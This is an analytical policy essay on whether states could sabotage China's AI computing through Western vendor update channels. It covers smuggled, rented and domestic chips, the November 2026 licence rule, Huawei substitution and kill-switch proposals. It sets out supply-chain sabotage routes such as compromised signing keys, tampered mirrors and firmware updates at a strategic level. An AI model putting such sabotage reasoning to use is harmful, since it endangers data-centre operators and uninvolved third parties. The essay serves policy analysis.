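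Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states can sabotage AI projects and already have reason to prepare for it. They argue that military hackers need little reason to develop attacks on AI data centres, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is their job even when little is at stake. They call security at most AI labs "remarkably lax". They also say that states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, and that large data centres are hard to hide underground from conventional weapons.

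This is better evidence for theft and physical attack than for cyber sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja link lax security to access to the labs' information, but a lab that cannot protect its research may still recover quickly from a wipe. Their example of a blocked supply chain is about hardware deliveries, not code. They don't explain how a state would get destructive code into a cluster and keep it there until needed. They also don't discuss vendors' update channels, and neither do MIRI or Wildeford and Delaney.

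They also argue that the scheme can be useful without stopping a determined rival. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money and effort protecting its projects, leaving less for research. It might also choose less dangerous methods if rivals tied their threats to fully automated AI research. The drain on research is probably smaller than they suppose, because operators already pay for private mirrors, staged updates and constant monitoring to keep their clusters reliable, though greater isolation or a second maker's hardware would cost more.

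Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a rival whether or not anyone can trace the attack. A company might indeed give up a project it expected to lose to sabotage. But they also want states to use limited sabotage to communicate growing alarm, which would work only if the victim knew that the damage was deliberate and which activity had provoked it. If a cluster crashed after a bad driver update, its engineers would probably look for a bug.

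Nobody has publicly shown that a state sabotaged an AI cluster through a vendor channel in any of the cases from ShadowHammer to AOMEI. In April 2025 MIRI asked why, apart from export controls, there were not yet threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress. States may have lacked the means, or may not have thought a rival's project dangerous enough to justify the risk. A victim may also have mistaken an attack for a hardware fault.

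## How far Western vendor channels reach into China's AI computing

If a Western government wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project, the target would most probably be Chinese. Whether it could do so through a vendor depends on whose code runs on the machines, which varies with how the developer got its chips. Chinese AI companies use Nvidia chips that were bought legally, smuggled into China or rented abroad, as well as domestic systems such as Huawei's Ascend.

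### Four sources of computing power

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad supply 24 per cent of China's AI computing and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 per cent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. That leaves about 54 per cent for legal purchases and domestic chips together.

The institute added up domestic production, legal imports, smuggling and overseas cloud services in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators (a model from 2022) that would provide the same computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the institute's total as 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. The smuggled share would then be about a million H100-equivalents, and the share rented through overseas clouds slightly more. The usual conversion divides a chip's peak speed by the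 H100's and ignores memory and software, so it can overstate what a weaker chip contributes.

All such totals are uncertain. In April 2026 *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated 2.8 million chips in the same four categories, with a likely range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It attributed the wide range mainly to smugglers' secrecy and to how little outsiders know about the amount of computing Chinese companies rent.

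Estimates of smuggling differ less than they seem to. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, roughly a third of China's computing, compared with the Institute for Progress's 22 per cent. But Epoch AI's figures make sense only if its total for China leaves out rented chips, which the Institute for Progress includes. Without them, the Institute's smuggled share would be 22 out of 76, or 29 per cent.

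The evidence behind these estimates is indirect. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that many more went undetected. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and company data to trace restricted chips to China, some of them through universities.

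Recent legal purchases are small. In December 2025 the United States began to allow sales to China of the H200, which is less powerful than Nvidia's newest chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since, which is less than 1 per cent of 4.6 million. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) attributes the low number to difficult American conditions and Beijing's reported reluctance to buy. Most legally bought chips must therefore be older models or the weaker versions that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

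### Nvidia chips inside China

An Nvidia accelerator in a Chinese data centre runs Nvidia's firmware and driver, whoever owns the chip. Other suppliers provide the code in the rest of the server. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the company sells its chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' components (The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*).

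A server from a Chinese maker may still run American code. iTnews listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, as a customer for AMI's management-controller software. The main processor often comes from Intel or AMD, which can correct it after the sale by issuing microcode, a small signed file that changes how the processor carries out certain instructions. The server loads this file each time it starts. Operators usually receive it inside an update from the server maker or the operating system's distributor, so they may install Intel's code without dealing with Intel.

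The virtualisation software that divides one physical server among several users may also be American. VMware is the best-known commercial product, though many operators use KVM, which is part of Linux. Nvidia makes many of the network cards and switches that link accelerators. The open-source packages installed on these systems come from public collections, most of which are run from outside China. Chinese universities and cloud companies keep mirrors of these collections, but a mirror that copies new releases automatically would also copy a tampered one.

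H200 chips sold to China could also be physically tampered with. ServerNews reports that the export terms require Chinese buyers to make the chips available for independent testing in the United States, so someone there handles the chips before a Chinese operator can use them. There is no evidence that anyone has altered one, but Chinese security officials would probably still worry about the risk.

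The owner of a smuggled server can still download Nvidia's public drivers but cannot get support from Nvidia, including new server firmware. The server therefore probably runs the firmware it arrived with or a version that a reseller supplied. A tampered firmware update would be less likely to reach it, but flaws that Nvidia has already fixed would stay unpatched for longer.

Smuggled chips are also hard to find, which matters to an attacker who wants to hit one developer. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that Nvidia audited the company and could not locate about 50,000 of them, though Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

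Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents indicating that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the documents, the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, an attacker working from Nvidia's customer records would have had no reason to connect those servers with an AI company.

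### Rented chips and the countries that host them

Western vendor channels reach rented chips most fully, because the machines are new, Nvidia and its partners support them openly, and the data centre's operator usually decides when to install updates. Rented chips also matter more than a 24 per cent share suggests. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that they provide about a fifth of China's computing but a third of the computing that can train the most advanced models, because they are in larger clusters. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese companies had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China.

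Some of the code on rented servers may come through a Chinese-owned company. Aivres, an American subsidiary of Inspur, holds the highest rank in Nvidia's partner scheme. Korea JoongAng Daily, citing the *New York Times*, says Aivres built about $3 billion worth of Blackwell servers that went to data centres in South-East Asia. The accelerators in these servers run Nvidia's firmware, but the boot firmware and controller software presumably came from Aivres.

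Sabotage of these machines would harm people outside China first. By ChinaTalk's count of data from Epoch AI, three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94 per cent of the tracked overseas computing at sites linked to Chinese tenants. An attacker would therefore have only three sites to identify to reach most of this computing. But the servers belong to the operators or their suppliers, and the American investment firm Bain Capital backs the company that runs one of the sites. Other customers may also be using servers on the same network. Most victims of the Viasat attack were likewise outside the target country, Ukraine.

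The Chinese developer might lose fairly little if it had checkpoints elsewhere and could rent computing capacity from another provider. Malaysia would have suffered an attack on its territory in a dispute it was not part of.

### The licence rule of November 2026

The United States can cut off access to rented chips through regulation, without hacking. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS (2026)). The rule took effect four days later.

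According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the official measure of chip speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

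The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, chips already installed abroad may need a licence if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. Suppliers must also treat a data centre's refusal to say who its customers are as a warning sign, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for qualifying American buyers.

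In the rule's first weeks, some Nvidia distributors reportedly refused to supply anyone who rents even small amounts to Chinese companies, although the rule allows this. Korea JoongAng Daily cited reports that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for data-centre capacity in Indonesia and that Zhipu AI may have to postpone its next model to 2027. Either company could have had reasons other than the rule.

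ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented computing the rule actually blocks will set back China's most advanced computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The estimate depends heavily on enforcement. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing used only to recommend content, such as choosing videos in an app. A company that rents chips for recommendations could be tempted to train models on them.

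A government that wants to slow a rival's project would have good reason to prefer such a rule to sabotage. It can state its terms openly, grant or refuse a licence, and change its mind. The rival also knows who acted and why, which would be much less clear after an unexplained crash. But the rule applies only to machines that depend on American suppliers, and it gives Chinese developers a reason to stop using those suppliers.

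The rule may also affect updates, because Morrison Foerster says it covers software associated with the chips. Whether that includes routine drivers and firmware depends on how officials classify them. If it does, an unlicensed data centre might have to go without security fixes as well as new chips, but tampered updates would not reach it either.

### Inside a Huawei server

A Huawei AI server replaces most Western parts. Its accelerators are Ascend chips, and its main processor is usually Huawei's Kunpeng. Huawei also supplies the management controller, called iBMC, and started openEuler, the version of Linux that many of these servers run. Programmers use Huawei's CANN software instead of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming accelerators. Other Chinese server makers can buy boot firmware from domestic suppliers, such as Byosoft in Nanjing, instead of from AMI.

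A server may run controller software from a company other than the one whose brand it carries. Huawei was also on iTnews' list of AMI customers, so at least some of its products have used American controller software. That software was most likely in its servers with Intel processors, a business Huawei later sold, but an operator with older Huawei machines would have to check whether they use it.

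Some components are still foreign. The hardest to replace is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an accelerator. Epoch AI found that Huawei has been adding stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory to the limited domestic supply. Kunpeng processors use the instruction set (the list of commands a processor understands) of the British company Arm.

Sabotage by update depends much more on whether a foreign company can still send code to a component than on whether it designed the component. The maker of a foreign memory chip has no ordinary way to change it after delivery. Arm licenses its instruction set but does not send updates to Huawei's processors. Either the memory chip or the processor could in theory contain something hidden before delivery, but whoever hid it would have had to decide years earlier what it should do.

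| Part of the server | Foreign element | Who supplies new code today |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend accelerator and CANN | Some of the memory | Huawei |
| Kunpeng processor | Arm instruction set | Huawei |
| Management controller | AMI software on some older servers, possibly | Huawei |
| Boot firmware | Open-source code that Intel began | Huawei or another Chinese supplier |
| Operating system | Linux kernel, which developers worldwide maintain | Chinese distributor, which takes changes from the Linux project |
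| AI libraries such as PyTorch | Most of the code | An international project, often through a Chinese mirror |

The last two rows are the live foreign channels. Both carry shared public code, so an attacker would have to hide a change from every other user and make it act only on Chinese machines. An attacker who held the firmware's signing key would be in a much better position.

### The H20 dispute and location checks

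The Chinese government has publicly raised concerns about American chips since at least July 2025, when its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location, and claimed that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The following week, its head of security wrote that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

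The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia's denial is believable because a hidden function in a product that researchers worldwide take apart would be a great commercial risk. But the denial concerned what was in the chip, and Nvidia could later change how the chip behaves through an ordinary firmware or driver release. A Chinese operator has to either trust every future release or refuse updates and leave flaws unfixed.

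American proposals make that trust harder. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require restricted chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to time a chip's reply to a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least about 26 milliseconds. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor but not in China.

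A check of this kind only narrows down where the chip can be, and it cannot damage anything. Its supporters want it mainly to expose smuggling, which it would do fairly well if the chip signed its answers and had an internet connection. The function that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for disabling smuggled chips would be a kill switch, whatever its purpose. Whoever controlled the list of authorised places, or stole the key that signs it, could disable chips that had never moved. This does not make the regulator right about the H20, but some American strategists have proposed in writing the kind of function it fears in later chips.

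The regulator's fear also differs from most of the precedents, in which attackers broke into the vendor, as they did with SolarWinds and M.E.Doc. Beijing has to consider that the US government might ask or order Nvidia to cooperate, in which case there would be no intrusion into Nvidia to detect.

### Replacing foreign software

In January 2026 the Chinese authorities told domestic companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, according to Reuters, which cited two people briefed on the matter. The firms included Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, Check Point and Broadcom's VMware. The authorities were reportedly worried that the products could collect confidential information and send it abroad. The notice is known only through Reuters' sources, so its exact terms and the number of companies that received it are unclear.

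The choice of products is a sensible defence against this kind of attack, as the CrowdStrike outage and the implants in Cisco's firewalls showed. Few of these products run on an AI cluster's servers, but they run on the administrators' computers.

The notice continued an older policy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Document 79, a 2022 directive, ordered state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that new purchasing guidelines steered government offices away from Intel and AMD processors and from Windows. Both policies apply to state bodies, but the best-known Chinese AI developers are private companies, which have bought whatever trained their models fastest. American export controls have put more pressure on those companies than Beijing's rules have.

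### What substitution leaves open

Chinese developers are moving to domestic chips for training models as well as running them. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. An analyst quoted there expects the shift to become "irreversible" once domestic hardware and software work well together. DeepSeek is also converting its libraries from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*). This work is slow, and a company would be reluctant to do it twice.

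The shortage of chips will hold the rest back. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that if it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Institute for Progress expected American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of China's computing in 2027, but made that forecast before the licence rule. If the rule works, rented chips will supply less than the institute expected, which will lower the American-designed share.

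*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects that strict enforcement of export controls, including an end to H200 sales, would give the United States 12 times as much computing as Chinese firms in 2027 instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or 5 if it grows quickly. Slow growth would leave Chinese developers with few machines altogether, and few that a Western vendor could reach. With quick growth they would have many machines, but nearly all would run Chinese firmware.

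A saboteur would care less about how much Western code China's clusters run on average than about the code on the target cluster. A government-backed project to build the most advanced AI would probably be among the first to get scarce domestic chips, because Beijing would worry most about foreign interference there. Western vendor channels could then still reach most of China's ordinary AI computing but miss the one project a rival wanted to stop.

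An attacker would then have to use flaws in Chinese products. Huawei's firmware and software certainly have flaws, as every large vendor's do, and may have more because the platform is younger and fewer outsiders have tested it. But a flaw is much less useful to an attacker than an update channel, because the attacker has to find it, reach the machine through the operator's network, and use it before the vendor fixes it. Since 2021, Chinese law has required vendors to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days, so the government often knows about them early.

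Replacing Nvidia with Huawei moves the signing key to Shenzhen, so a foreign intelligence service could try to compromise Huawei's update channel instead. Breaking into Huawei's network would be the first step, and in 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had done this and copied some of Huawei's source code. The documents describe spying, and nobody has shown that the NSA tampered with an update. Huawei has since had more than a decade to improve its defences, and good reason to expect another attempt.

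American policy therefore works against itself in one respect. Each restriction that pushes a Chinese developer from Nvidia to Huawei slows that developer, but it also leaves fewer machines that accept software signed by an American company. The strategists who want the United States to keep both its lead in chips and a credible threat of sabotage have not said how they would make up for that loss.
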